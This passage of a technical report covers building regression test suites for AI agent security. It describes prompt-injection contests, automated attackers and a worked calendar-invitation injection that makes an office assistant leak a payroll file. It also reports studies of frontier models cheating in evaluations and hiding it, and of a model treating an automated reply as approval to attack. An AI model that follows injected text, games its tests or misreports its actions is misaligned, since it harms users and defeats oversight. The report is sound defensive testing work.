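Wycheproof can also use the same expected results for every company's software, because the relevant standard determines whether a digital signature is valid. Agent tests rarely have this advantage. Whether an agent may send a file, for example, depends on the user, the file, the recipient and the company's policy, so each company usually needs its own test environment and pass rule for a shared attack.

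### The OWASP Core Rule Set

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for such firewalls, maintained by a community within OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. *CRS Documentation* says the rules aim to detect general types of attack with as few false alarms as possible. Of these precedents, the rule set is the closest to the office assistant's action monitor, which also has to stop harmful actions without blocking ordinary work.

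In 2017 the OWASP CRS project released FTW, a testing framework built with researchers from the internet company Fastly. The project hoped the tests would also serve as a minimum benchmark for comparing firewalls, because earlier comparisons had made little effort to measure whether the products stopped attacks (OWASP CRS, 2017). Each test sends a request and compares the response with the expected one. A test can have several stages, so it can log in first or deliver an attack in parts. When a firewall starts letting an old attack through, the report shows which test and file failed.

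Anyone who submits a new firewall rule must also submit positive and negative tests, according to the FTW project description on Ecosyste.ms. In an example from Go-FTW, a newer program for running the tests, the first test checks that the firewall blocks a malicious request and logs the rule responsible. The second checks that an ordinary request goes through and that the same rule does not appear in the log.

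Checking the log prevents the common mistake of crediting the new rule with a block that another rule made. A test that checked only whether the firewall blocked the request could pass even if the new rule had never worked. The supplier case has the same weakness if the permission list stops the payroll email before it reaches the monitor.

The project replaced the original FTW program after it reached its limits in maintainability and performance, according to the Go-FTW description on Ecosyste.ms. OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* still recommends the old program for older versions of the rules. The tests remained usable after the change because the project had stored them as plain data files, and developers have since packaged them for other software, as pkg.go.dev shows. An agent team that writes its attacks directly into the harness code would have much more to rewrite when it changes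 tools.

These tests show whether each rule still handles the requests its author thought of, but not how many other versions of the attack would get past it.

### Antivirus test sets

Antivirus testing had to keep up with threats that changed faster. The WildList, which the researcher Joe Wells started in 1993, recorded viruses that were infecting real computers, rather than those known only from laboratories. Volunteers, many of whom worked for antivirus companies, sent in reports, and a virus joined the main list once two of them reported it. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin used the list for its VB100 award, introduced in 1998. To earn the award, a product had to detect every virus on the list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.

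The two-report rule kept out rare and mistaken entries, but it also delayed the listing of new viruses. Participating antivirus companies received samples of the listed viruses, so their products could pass by recognising files the companies already had. The list also concentrated on programs that copy themselves, while criminals increasingly used trojans, which don't. By the late 2000s, a perfect score was weak evidence that a product would stop a new attack.

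In 2008, antivirus companies and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to improve anti-malware testing. Under its principles, published that year, testers should not endanger the public, should be reasonably open about their methods, and should check that samples are correctly labelled as malicious or harmless. They should also balance their measurements so that a product can't win by blocking everything. AMTSO's guidance on dynamic testing covers running malicious programs on a computer with the product active, which tests more of the product's defences than scanning a folder of stored files.

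AMTSO had a different problem, because the companies under test had a say in its rules. In 2018 it adopted a standard for how testers should announce tests and deal with vendors. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and several vendors that year, alleging that they had conspired against testers who didn't follow the standard. It later dropped the case. Vendors had useful knowledge about whether a test was fair, but they also had an obvious interest in tests that they would pass. The builders of an agent's controls are in the same position when they help choose the test cases.

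### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, renews its ATT&CK Evaluations with each round. Since 2018, it has staged intrusions against commercial security products using its ATT&CK catalogue, which describes the methods that real attackers use. Each round imitates one or more known groups. The first imitated APT3, the second imitated APT29, and later rounds imitated criminal gangs and other state-linked hackers.

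When MITRE imitates a new group, the methods change, so a vendor can't rely on having fixed what the previous round exposed. But vendors learn in advance which group MITRE will imitate and can prepare for it. Rounds are also hard to compare, because a product that detects more steps of this year's intrusion than last year's may have improved, or the intrusion may have been easier to spot. MITRE could tell which by running the old intrusion against the new product, as a regression test would.

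MITRE publishes detailed evaluation results without naming a winner, and vendors have often picked out the most favorable figures. The 2024 round added a check for false alarms, which makes it harder for a product to look good by raising more alerts.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three prominent participants, stayed out of the 2025 round. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on new products and its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also said they were putting their resources into product development and customers' needs. These explanations are plausible, because every new round requires specialists to prepare for it and take part, though a vendor would be unlikely to announce that it feared a bad result. Renewing a test suite makes work for the vendors being tested as well as for the testers, and a voluntary suite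 can lose participants when that work becomes too much.

### How well the comparison with software holds

Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input, so an engineer can rerun an exploit once after a patch to see whether the patch stopped it. An agent may behave differently each time. In the supplier case, the payroll file left the company in three of 20 runs. If the true rate is 15% and nobody fixes the flaw, a single rerun will still pass 85% of the time, and 20 reruns will all pass about 4% of the time.

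Some software bugs are also hard to reproduce. Shirai and Nourry (2026) compared fuzzing results across programming languages and found that unreproducible bugs were more frequent in Go and rare in Rust. ClusterFuzz gives such bugs low priority, which makes sense when most failures are repeatable. A red-team suite that did the same would discard many of its findings, including the leaked payroll file.

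ClusterFuzz makes an exception when the same kind of crash appears very often, filing a bug report even without a reliable way to reproduce it. It then checks the crash statistics daily and closes the report after two weeks without a crash. This exception suits agents better than the usual rule. An agent team can likewise judge a repair by how often the failure occurs, but it has to keep trying the attack, because two weeks without a failure is little evidence if nobody sent the agent a hostile email.

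Repairs also differ. A programmer can often find the faulty lines, see why they are wrong and remove the cause for every input that passes through them, but nobody can point to the line in a language model that makes it obey instructions in a supplier's email. After training the model further or tightening its prompt, a team has to try other wordings to estimate how many still work. Project Zero's counts suggest that the difference is partly one of degree, since software vendors also block the demonstrated route and miss the others. But their engineers can inspect the code to see which routes remain.

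Fuzzing failures are also easier to detect, because a crash is easy to recognise, whereas an agent's failure may need a carefully written grader. A fuzzer can also use code coverage to decide automatically, though imperfectly, which inputs to keep. Agent suites have no equally good measure of how much of the attack space they have explored. A team can count the tools, data sources and types of harm its cases involve, but two emails that look different to a person may test the same weakness in the model.

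Most of the working habits carry over with some changes:

| Practice in software security | What changes when a model is involved |
|---|---|
| Rerun every stored exploit after a change | Run each attack many times and compare rates; include changes made by the model's provider |
| Try the original exploit on the patch, then look for variants | Try new wordings and new routes into the agent before closing the finding |
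| Give each rule an attack to block and a harmless request to allow | Use several harmless requests, including some that resemble the attack |
| Keep tests beside the code and update them together | Treat prompts, tool descriptions and permission settings as code |
| Confirm that the tests really ran | Also confirm that the attack still works with the control switched off |

The old pattern works almost unchanged for controls that follow fixed rules. The office assistant's permission list is ordinary software, so a test can send it a request directly, without involving a language model, and should get the same answer every time. Suppose testers discover that the permission list allows a message to an internal mailing list that forwards to a private address. A programmer can make the permission check look up every final recipient before allowing a message. The team can then save that case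 as a test, add another in which the outside address is in a mailing list nested inside the first, and run both in a fraction of a second whenever someone changes the code or settings.

The same goes for most sandbox rules, such as a ban on outside connections. An action monitor made of written rules also gives repeatable answers, although, like the Core Rule Set, it may miss attacks that its authors didn't foresee. If the monitor is itself a language model, its verdict on the same email can change from run to run. A company that tests each control separately can limit repeated runs to the controls whose answers can vary.

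## Where new tests come from

A suite can only rerun attacks that somebody has already found. New tests come from expert red teams, public competitions, bounty and disclosure programmes, incidents, and automated attackers. These sources reveal different kinds of weakness, so a team that relies on only one will keep missing the same kinds.

| Source | What it finds best | Main cost | Speed | Blind spots |
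|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red team | Failures that involve several components, and routes nobody has listed | Skilled people's time | Days or weeks for each system | Ideas that a few testers don't have |
| Public competition | Many working attacks on widely used models | Prizes, a platform and judging | Thousands of attacks in weeks, then a gap | The company's own tools, data and permissions |
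| Bounty or disclosure programme | Weaknesses in the live product | Payments, and staff to sort reports | Unpredictable | Anything the policy excludes |
| Incidents | Failures in real use, with or without an attacker | Harm already done, and the investigation | After the event | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Automated attackers | Variations on known weaknesses | Computing, and checking the results | Hours, after any change | Harms the grader can't recognise |

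### Expert red teams

Experts can study how a system is built before they attack it. On the office assistant, they could read the permission list, then target whatever it leaves open, such as calendar invitations. They can also tailor attacks to one model, which is how CAISI's joint team raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

Finding enough skilled testers is difficult. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that attacking agents takes far more technical skill than fooling chatbots did, so fewer people can do it. His company sells red-teaming, which gives him a reason to stress how scarce the skill is. But his explanation is plausible, since a tester now has to write a persuasive message and also set up a website or code repository for the agent to read. Gray Swan also runs private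 contests in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements, which gives developers more testers for systems they can't show to the public.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A public competition brings in many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers, CAISI and the UK's AISI. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 of these scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer by mouse and keyboard in eight.

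Participants controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply, because that reply is often all the user reads. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually scored the reply.

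Every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in these results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them. (The other four scenarios came from an opening round that the organisers left out.)

These rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated from all attempts or only from submissions. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, so the 8,648 successes are about 13% of submissions but only 3% of attempts. A team comparing two contests needs to check which measure each one uses.

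The contest was easier than a real attack because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but harder because they had only one turn to succeed. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any extra filters around the models, so the results, like CAISI's, measure only the models' own resistance.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. This doesn't prove that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed could count again. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct weaknesses were found, let alone how many remain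 undiscovered.

#### From successes to a test set

To turn the results into a benchmark, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Some combinations had fewer than nine or none, so the total was 2,679 attacks. The limit stopped the weakest models from adding thousands of easy successes, but they still supplied most of the set, while Claude Opus 4.5 supplied only 44 attacks.

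When the organisers reran the set on every model, between 44% and 81% of those 44 attacks worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team with room for only a few new cases should therefore start with attacks that beat the most resistant model available. It should rerun them before adding them, because many attacks failed the second time even on the model they had originally worked on.

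The set could also test models that weren't in the contest. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers didn't give everyone the same data:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| Participating AI developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| AISI and CAISI | All the competition data |
| The public | The test software and scenarios, plus 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models |
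| Anyone who asks | An evaluation against the full set, run by the organisers |

Withholding working attacks protects users, since a public list would also help criminals. But a company that built its office assistant on a closed model can download only attacks known to fail on that model. To test harder attacks, it has to request an evaluation or find its own.

CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements and advise on future contests.

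#### Later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues said they would "endeavor to deliver quarterly updates" through further contests, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform and opened its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes, and that the contest has new scenarios every week until 2 November.

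On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker that compares models on several risks, including indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, although it also does private work for AI developers. Like other benchmarks, the tracker doesn't test an organization's own permissions or action monitor.

The competitions have continued, but a promise to "endeavor" is a weak basis for another company's maintenance schedule. A contest also covers only the scenarios its organisers and sponsors choose. If the office assistant gets a new payments tool in January, its owner can't wait for somebody else to write a payments scenario.

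### Bounty and disclosure programmes

A disclosure programme gives outsiders a way to report a weakness, and a bounty programme also pays them for it. Within the limits the company sets, these outsiders can test the live product with its real settings, unlike contestants in a simulated office.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI proposed adapting these programmes to AI. They recommended that developers define clearly what is in scope, deal with straightforward weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The last point is especially important for agents, because a report that "the assistant leaked a file" is hard to turn into a test unless it also includes the conversation, the text the agent read, and the date and version.

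Many companies don't yet make such reports easy. Researchers examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025 and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The policies generally accepted reports about unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks, in which somebody uses prompts to get a model to break its rules.

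Vendors may classify agent hijacking differently. If a supplier's email makes the assistant send out the payroll file, one vendor might treat it as a data leak, while another might call it a jailbreak and reject the report. An outsider who expects a rejection may not report it, and the suite misses a possible test. A company can avoid this by stating in its policy that it wants reports of any text that makes the agent take a forbidden action.

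Bounties cost more per finding than contests. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. The Arena's prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. This comparison makes the Arena look cheaper than it was, because it leaves out staff and computing costs and because many of the successful attacks were small variations on each other.

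Contests and bug bounties can overlap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, lists the Black contest as a bug bounty.

### Incidents and records of real work

An incident shows that a failure can happen in real use, and the agent's log often contains most of the material for a test. For example, if the office assistant reads a shared document and then sends a customer list to a stranger, the log should contain the employee's request, every tool call and everything the tools returned.

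An engineer first finds the step where the hostile text reached the agent. She uses everything before that step as the starting state, replacing the real names and files with invented ones. She marks the spot where the text appeared and writes a pass rule that checks whether the list left the company. The current version of the assistant then runs from that point. The original text becomes the first test case, and red-teamers can later put new attacks in the same spot.

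Some incidents involve no attacker. If the assistant sent the list out as a shortcut, for example, there is no hostile text to store, so the test has to recreate the task and whatever led to the shortcut, such as an approved tool that kept failing.

Two groups have built tests this way from records of agents' work, though not from incidents. For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues based the conversations in their coding scenarios on transcripts from real coding tools. Attacks succeeded less often in these scenarios (2.5%) than in scenarios with other tools (4.8%), perhaps because the transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. For Reflection, Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding agents and personal agents at work. It chose places where any attacker could plausibly add text of any length and gave each record a harmful goal that the agent could complete in one turn.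 It then replayed the record from the chosen place with a new attack.

Reflection warns that replaying a record on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour. The new model continues from steps it might never have taken. If it then behaves oddly, the team can't easily tell whether the attack or the unfamiliar history was responsible.

A stored record also tests only one moment. Reflection tried both fixed and live scenarios, this time with a malicious user instead of hidden text. In the fixed version, the model had to continue a prepared sequence of steps, and Beam never complied with the harmful request. In the live version, another model played the user for up to 15 turns and adapted its approach, and Beam complied in 14.5% of runs. GPT-OSS-120B complied in 0.9% of fixed runs and 47% of live ones. The two versions used different scenarios and scoring, so the gap doesn't precisely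 measure what fixed records miss, but it is still a good reason to let an attacker vary an incident instead of only replaying it.

Incidents can only supply tests if people notice them, which is their greatest weakness as a source. Most of the Arena's successful attacks left no sign in the agent's final reply, so an employee who reads only that reply would have nothing to report. A team can find more cases by reviewing actions that the monitor blocked or that an employee refused to approve. In those cases at least one control worked, but the agent still tried to do something it shouldn't have.

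### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is a program, usually built on a language model, that writes attacks, checks the results and tries again. It can run overnight every time the agent changes, a schedule no human team could keep up for long.

#### CART

Zhang, Lv and colleagues built a system at Microsoft that uses each test result to choose the next test (*CART*, 2026). One model writes the attack, a second model or agent receives it, and a third model judges the outcome. Agents get simulated tools that record each call but can't reach a real mailbox or network.

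CART first tries each category of risk once, then chooses among them by Thompson sampling. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), and it tests the category with the highest draw. A category with three failures in ten tests draws 0.33 on average, and one with no failures in 20 tests draws about 0.05. An untested category averages 0.5, so it still gets chosen. About every fourth test, CART instead asks for a stored case from an existing benchmark to adapt. It also has to vary details such as the setting, language or role, to avoid repeatedly rewording one successful attack.

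Zhang and colleagues tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, starting from 4,090 stored cases. CART produced failures at a higher rate than replaying the stored cases unchanged for every model where they could compare the two. The gap was widest for agents, where replaying the cases produced almost no failures. But they give no confidence intervals, and the failures they count include problems such as made-up facts and excessive refusals, which a suite for agent controls would handle separately.

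CART's failure rate also doesn't measure how often an agent fails in normal use, because CART is designed to keep testing where the agent fails. In one run of 99 tests, 58 of the 87 tests after the opening round covered only two categories. This helps explore a weakness but leaves few tests for the other categories.

#### SIRAJ

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of the agent's tools, so its method suits a company whose agent appears in no public benchmark. A model lists specific harms that the tools make possible, such as leaking a password, and writes several test cases for each. Each new case must differ from the earlier ones in the sequence of tools involved or in how the environment is hostile. A second model then uses these cases to attack the agent. When the agent refuses, the second model reads the record of the agent's actions and rewrites the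 case, up to three times.

SIRAJ produced an average of 28.4 different tool sequences for each agent and type of risk, compared with 5.8 in a fixed public benchmark. Most of that difference came from writing more tests, since SIRAJ generated 1,920 cases and the benchmark had 429. With only 429 cases, SIRAJ's average fell to 6.6. A simpler generator that also wrote 1,920 cases averaged only 15.6, which is a fairer sign that SIRAJ's method works.

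Zhou and colleagues also showed that the attacker doesn't have to be a large model. They trained a small model on successful attacks by DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times its size. Training raised the small model's success rate against GPT-5 agents from 25.5% to 54.3% on cases the agent had at first refused, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 52.2%. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these rates are out of date, but the cost saving should still interest a company that wants to run attacks every night. The small model did less well with tools it hadn't seen in training, and DeepSeek-R1 remained better on those.

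#### Developers' own attackers

AI developers now routinely use automated attackers when building models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind describes running a set of adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. Including past versions helps to show whether a rise in successful attacks comes from a better attack or a weaker model.

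OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), it learns by playing against defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Arena, using scenarios GPT-Red hadn't trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show whether GPT-Red or humans would find more attacks for the same money, because GPT-Red's training was on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest projects.

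GPT-Red practised on a simulated AI-run vending machine, then attacked the real one in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. By July 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are sent straight to the model instead of hidden in something it reads. That rate is low partly because the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded.

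Most companies can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal to stop its attack skills from reaching criminals, but they can hire a testing service instead. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned partly from techniques people used in the Arena, and it makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection commissioned Shade in addition to its own tests, which used one fixed attack. The company acknowledges that its own tests couldn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Shade was trained against Claude models, so it may be better at attacking them than other models. A buyer should ask which models a service's attacker was trained against before using it to compare models.

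### Repeated findings and mistaken judges

Automated attackers produce far more results than a team can read, and many are versions of the same finding. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a larger collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. To limit repetition, CART uses summaries of earlier attacks when it writes a new one, but only of the 12 most recent and the five highest-scoring, so it can still repeat an older idea.

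A team should therefore group findings by the weakness they exploit before adding any to the suite. If 500 supplier emails all work because the monitor ignores text in attachments, the suite needs only a handful of them, plus some attacks that use other kinds of attachment. Software can help by grouping texts with similar meanings, as Dziemian and colleagues did to find the group of 63, but a person still has to decide whether two attacks that look different would need the same fix.

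The judging model can be wrong as well. Zhou and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 runs. That level of agreement is good enough when half the attacks succeed, but it can be useless when almost none do. If 20 of 1,000 attacks get past the office assistant's controls, and the judge catches all 20 but also wrongly reports 3% of the harmless runs, about 29 of the 49 reported failures will be false alarms.

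With an adaptive attacker, the judge also influences which attacks come next. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.5 as the attacker against Kimi K2.6 with seven different judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 27.7% with Claude as the judge to 77.0% with Gemini. When the same judges scored unchanged benchmark cases, their rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. The spread was probably larger with the adaptive attacker partly because each judge's verdicts steered it towards different weaknesses.

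In a separate, more encouraging check, six other language models reviewed 282 of Kimi's verdicts and agreed with 98.9% of them. But language models might share the same blind spots, so Zhang and colleagues recommend human checks before anyone makes broad claims about safety.

Programs can grade most of the office assistant's cases. The judging model grades the harder questions, such as whether the assistant misled the employee about what it had done. Its verdicts on those questions most need a person's review before a finding enters the suite.

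## Turning a finding into a repeatable and safe test

Suppose a red-teamer discovers that an outsider can get the payroll file through the office assistant's calendar. She sends an employee a meeting invitation with hostile text in the description. When the employee asks the assistant for help preparing for the next day's meetings, it attaches the payroll file to the meeting and adds an outside address to the guest list. The calendar service then sends the file to the new guest.

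The finding is serious, but so far it consists of one transcript and a paragraph of explanation. These don't show how often the attack works, which control should have stopped it, or whether a repair has worked.

### From report to accepted test

An engineer who wasn't involved tries to repeat the attack from the written report alone, in a fresh copy of the environment. If she has to ask for a missing detail, such as the assistant's version or what else was in the calendar, she adds it to the report. The file leaves the company in four of her first ten attempts, which is enough to continue, though measuring the rate properly takes more runs. If the file had never left, she would have checked whether the model or a control had changed since the report. She would also have kept the finding open, because ten runs can easily miss a rare failure.

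Next, she removes whatever the attack doesn't need. The original invitation had a made-up agenda, a claim of urgency and a finance director's signature. She takes out one element at a time and repeats the runs. Removing the urgency or the signature makes no visible difference, so she deletes both. Without the agenda, the assistant nearly always ignores the request, so the agenda stays. The shorter attack is easier to understand and has fewer parts that can break later. She keeps the ordinary messages and meetings around it, because a nearly empty calendar would help the agent recognise a test.

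She then looks for the control that failed. The permission list allowed the assistant to edit the calendar, as the company intended. The sandbox wasn't involved because the assistant ran no program. Only emails required human approval, so the employee never saw a request. The monitor received the calendar change and let it through. When the engineer sends the same change directly to the monitor, it passes every time because the monitor's rules treat all calendar changes as internal.

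Two controls therefore have the same gap, and each needs its own test. If one test covered both, fixing either control would make the test pass and hide the gap in the other.

| Test | Set-up | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The hostile invitation; a script approves every request | The file reaches no outside guest |
| Human approval | The same invitation with the monitor off; a script refuses every request | The approval step holds back every attempt to share the file |
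| Monitor alone | The recorded calendar change, sent directly to the monitor | The monitor blocks it |
| Harmless lookalike | The employee asks the assistant to invite the company's accountant and attach the agenda; a script approves | The accountant receives the agenda |

A repair that recognised only this invitation would pass the first three tests, so the engineer also writes variants, changing one thing at a time. She rewords the request, moves it from the description to an attachment, and tries other ways of sending information outside, such as a shared document that notifies an outside reader. Feng and colleagues' test software can put hostile text before, after or in place of a tool's genuine result, which is another easy way to vary an attack. She sets some variants aside for the held-back set before anyone starts on the repair.

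#### Harmless lookalikes

The quickest fix would be to ban outside guests from meetings with attachments. That would stop the attack, but it would also keep the accountant from getting the agenda. A lookalike reveals this overblocking only if it closely resembles the attack, because even a crude filter can distinguish a malicious invitation from a lunch reminder.

The accountant's meeting uses the same tool and sends a file outside, but at the employee's request. A second lookalike could be a genuine invitation that asks guests to bring last month's invoice. The assistant should mention that request in its summary without acting on it. A third could be a warning from the IT department that quotes a fake invitation. The assistant should be able to summarise the warning, even though a filter might remove the quoted text. The team should also record whether the employee has to approve any of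 these meetings twice, since people who see too many approval requests may stop reading them.

#### Duplicates, records and review

Before adding the tests, the engineer checks whether the suite already has them. Feng and colleagues compare cases by the type of harm, the resource at risk, the setting and the intended change to the environment, so that two cases that differ only in wording don't both stay. The engineer keeps the calendar attack because it reaches the same file as the old supplier email through a different tool, and a repair to one wouldn't necessarily fix the other. Five more reports of the same calendar gap become variants of that test.

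The record lists who found the weakness, the date, the affected versions, the control at fault, the eventual repair and the severity. The engineer rates the severity as high here because the file contains everyone's pay and anyone can send an invitation. The engineer doesn't base the rating on the four successes in ten attempts, since that rate may change with the next model.

Finally, a second person looks for flaws in the test. This reviewer switches off the controls to confirm that the attack still works, checks that the assistant can finish the employee's task by permitted means, and tries to find a way of leaking the file that the grader wouldn't detect. The test record names both the author and the reviewer. The suite's owner decides who may approve later changes.

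### Choosing and checking the grader

For a forbidden action, the best grader is usually a program that inspects the environment after the run. The supplier case's grader would have missed the calendar leak because it checks only the mail server and the sandbox's network log, and the calendar service delivers attachments itself. The team has to add the calendar's delivery record to both cases. It should also save one run with a leak and one without, and test the grader on both runs whenever somebody edits the grader.

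Feng and colleagues discard any case whose result depends on the model's hidden reasoning rather than on something observable. A language model writes a grading program once for each case, and the saved program grades every later run the same way. A small team could do the same, as long as a person reads each program before relying on it.

The team uses a model judge, like the one in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, to determine whether the assistant warned the employee about the invitation or described the leak as routine preparation. But the team first has to compare the judge's labels with human labels. Two people label a sample of transcripts separately and settle their disagreements, and the team then counts the judge's missed failures and false alarms.

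The sample needs plenty of real failures. If it has only five and the judge catches them all, the judge could still be missing 45% of failures, since a judge that bad would catch five in a row about one time in 20. If the judge catches all of 50 failures, the same reasoning puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 6%. The team can easily collect failures by running the agent with the controls switched off. It should repeat the comparison when it changes the judging model or its instructions, or when a new version of the agent writes in a noticeably different style.

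In 2025, AISI published *LLM judges on trial*, a statistical framework for assessing a model judge's reliability while answering the main research question. AISI also tested its own model judge for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its July 2026 study of models that broke the rules of hacking tests. The judge read each model's full record of reasoning and actions. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on cheating that people had already found to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats its results as minimum rates, which is sensible because the examples people found probably include too few of the kinds of cheating that people overlook.

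All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't part of the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer. When asked afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. The office assistant's grader therefore can't rely on the assistant's own account in the harmless runs either. The accountant might receive the agenda because the assistant found a way around the approval step.

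#### Broken tests in a widely used suite

Even a popular suite can have many faulty graders. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems with automated tests that check a model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, 27.6% of the set, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about a sixth of the whole set, even if the unaudited problems were all sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

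OpenAI examined cases where models failed, which reveal graders that reject good work. In a suite for agent controls, a grader that misses a leak is more dangerous, and its mistakes are recorded as passes, which few people investigate. Maintainers should therefore read a random sample of passing transcripts as well as the failures.

### What must stay the same between runs

The team has to record exactly what it ran each time, because a new model, tool or harness can shift results as much as a better monitor can.

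| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version and its settings, rather than a name such as "latest" |
| Prompt | The full text of the assistant's standing instructions |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and inputs, all of which the model reads |
| Data | The mailbox, calendar, files and search index, and the date on the simulated clock |
| Control settings | The permission list, the sandbox's network rules, the monitor's rules or model, and when approval applies |
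| Grader | The program's version, or the judging model's version and instructions |
| Harness | The software version, time limits and scripted replies |

A repeatable test needs fixed data, which is easy to forget. Feng and colleagues use a language model to write the commands that build each starting environment, then save those commands and replay them exactly on every run.

Scripted replies can affect a test's result as much as the attack does. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network where an automated reply to any request for permission told the model to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval to attack, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Editing a scripted reply therefore changes the test,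 since a script that answered "no" might have produced a different result.

Providers withdraw old model versions, so a team can't always keep using the same one. Before a version is withdrawn, the team should run the suite on the old and new versions in the same week, with everything else unchanged, to give later results a fair baseline. But the team learns little about today's product by testing a configuration that hasn't changed. To test an update, it changes only that item and runs the suite, then runs it again on the configuration that employees use.

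These records also help when someone finds a fault in the harness months later. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers of AI tests ask whether the tester could identify which of their runs used a faulty configuration. It recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" with the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed.

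### Storing the attack text

The suite's attacks work, or did until recently, so someone who stole them could use them on this company's assistant or another company's. The attacks also need to be kept away from AI systems. If the engineer saves the hostile invitation in the shared drive, the real office assistant may find it in a search and follow its instructions. A coding assistant that reads the test repository could do the same.

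The safest place to store the attacks is therefore a separate encrypted store that no working agent can search. The harness decrypts an attack just before the run, and the agent under test receives only the invitation. The grader, the expected result and the other attacks stay outside its sandbox, since AISI's models went looking for such material. Transcripts also contain the attacks, so they need the same protection. The team should also keep the attacks and transcripts out of training data. A unique marker string in every file lets the team search a training set for any that slipped in.

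Access can follow the work:

- Red-teamers and the suite's maintainers can read everything.
- Engineers repairing a control can read the attacks in their open findings, but not the held-back variants.
- Managers and customers can see a case's title, severity and results.
- Outside testers get only what their contract covers, through accounts that expire.

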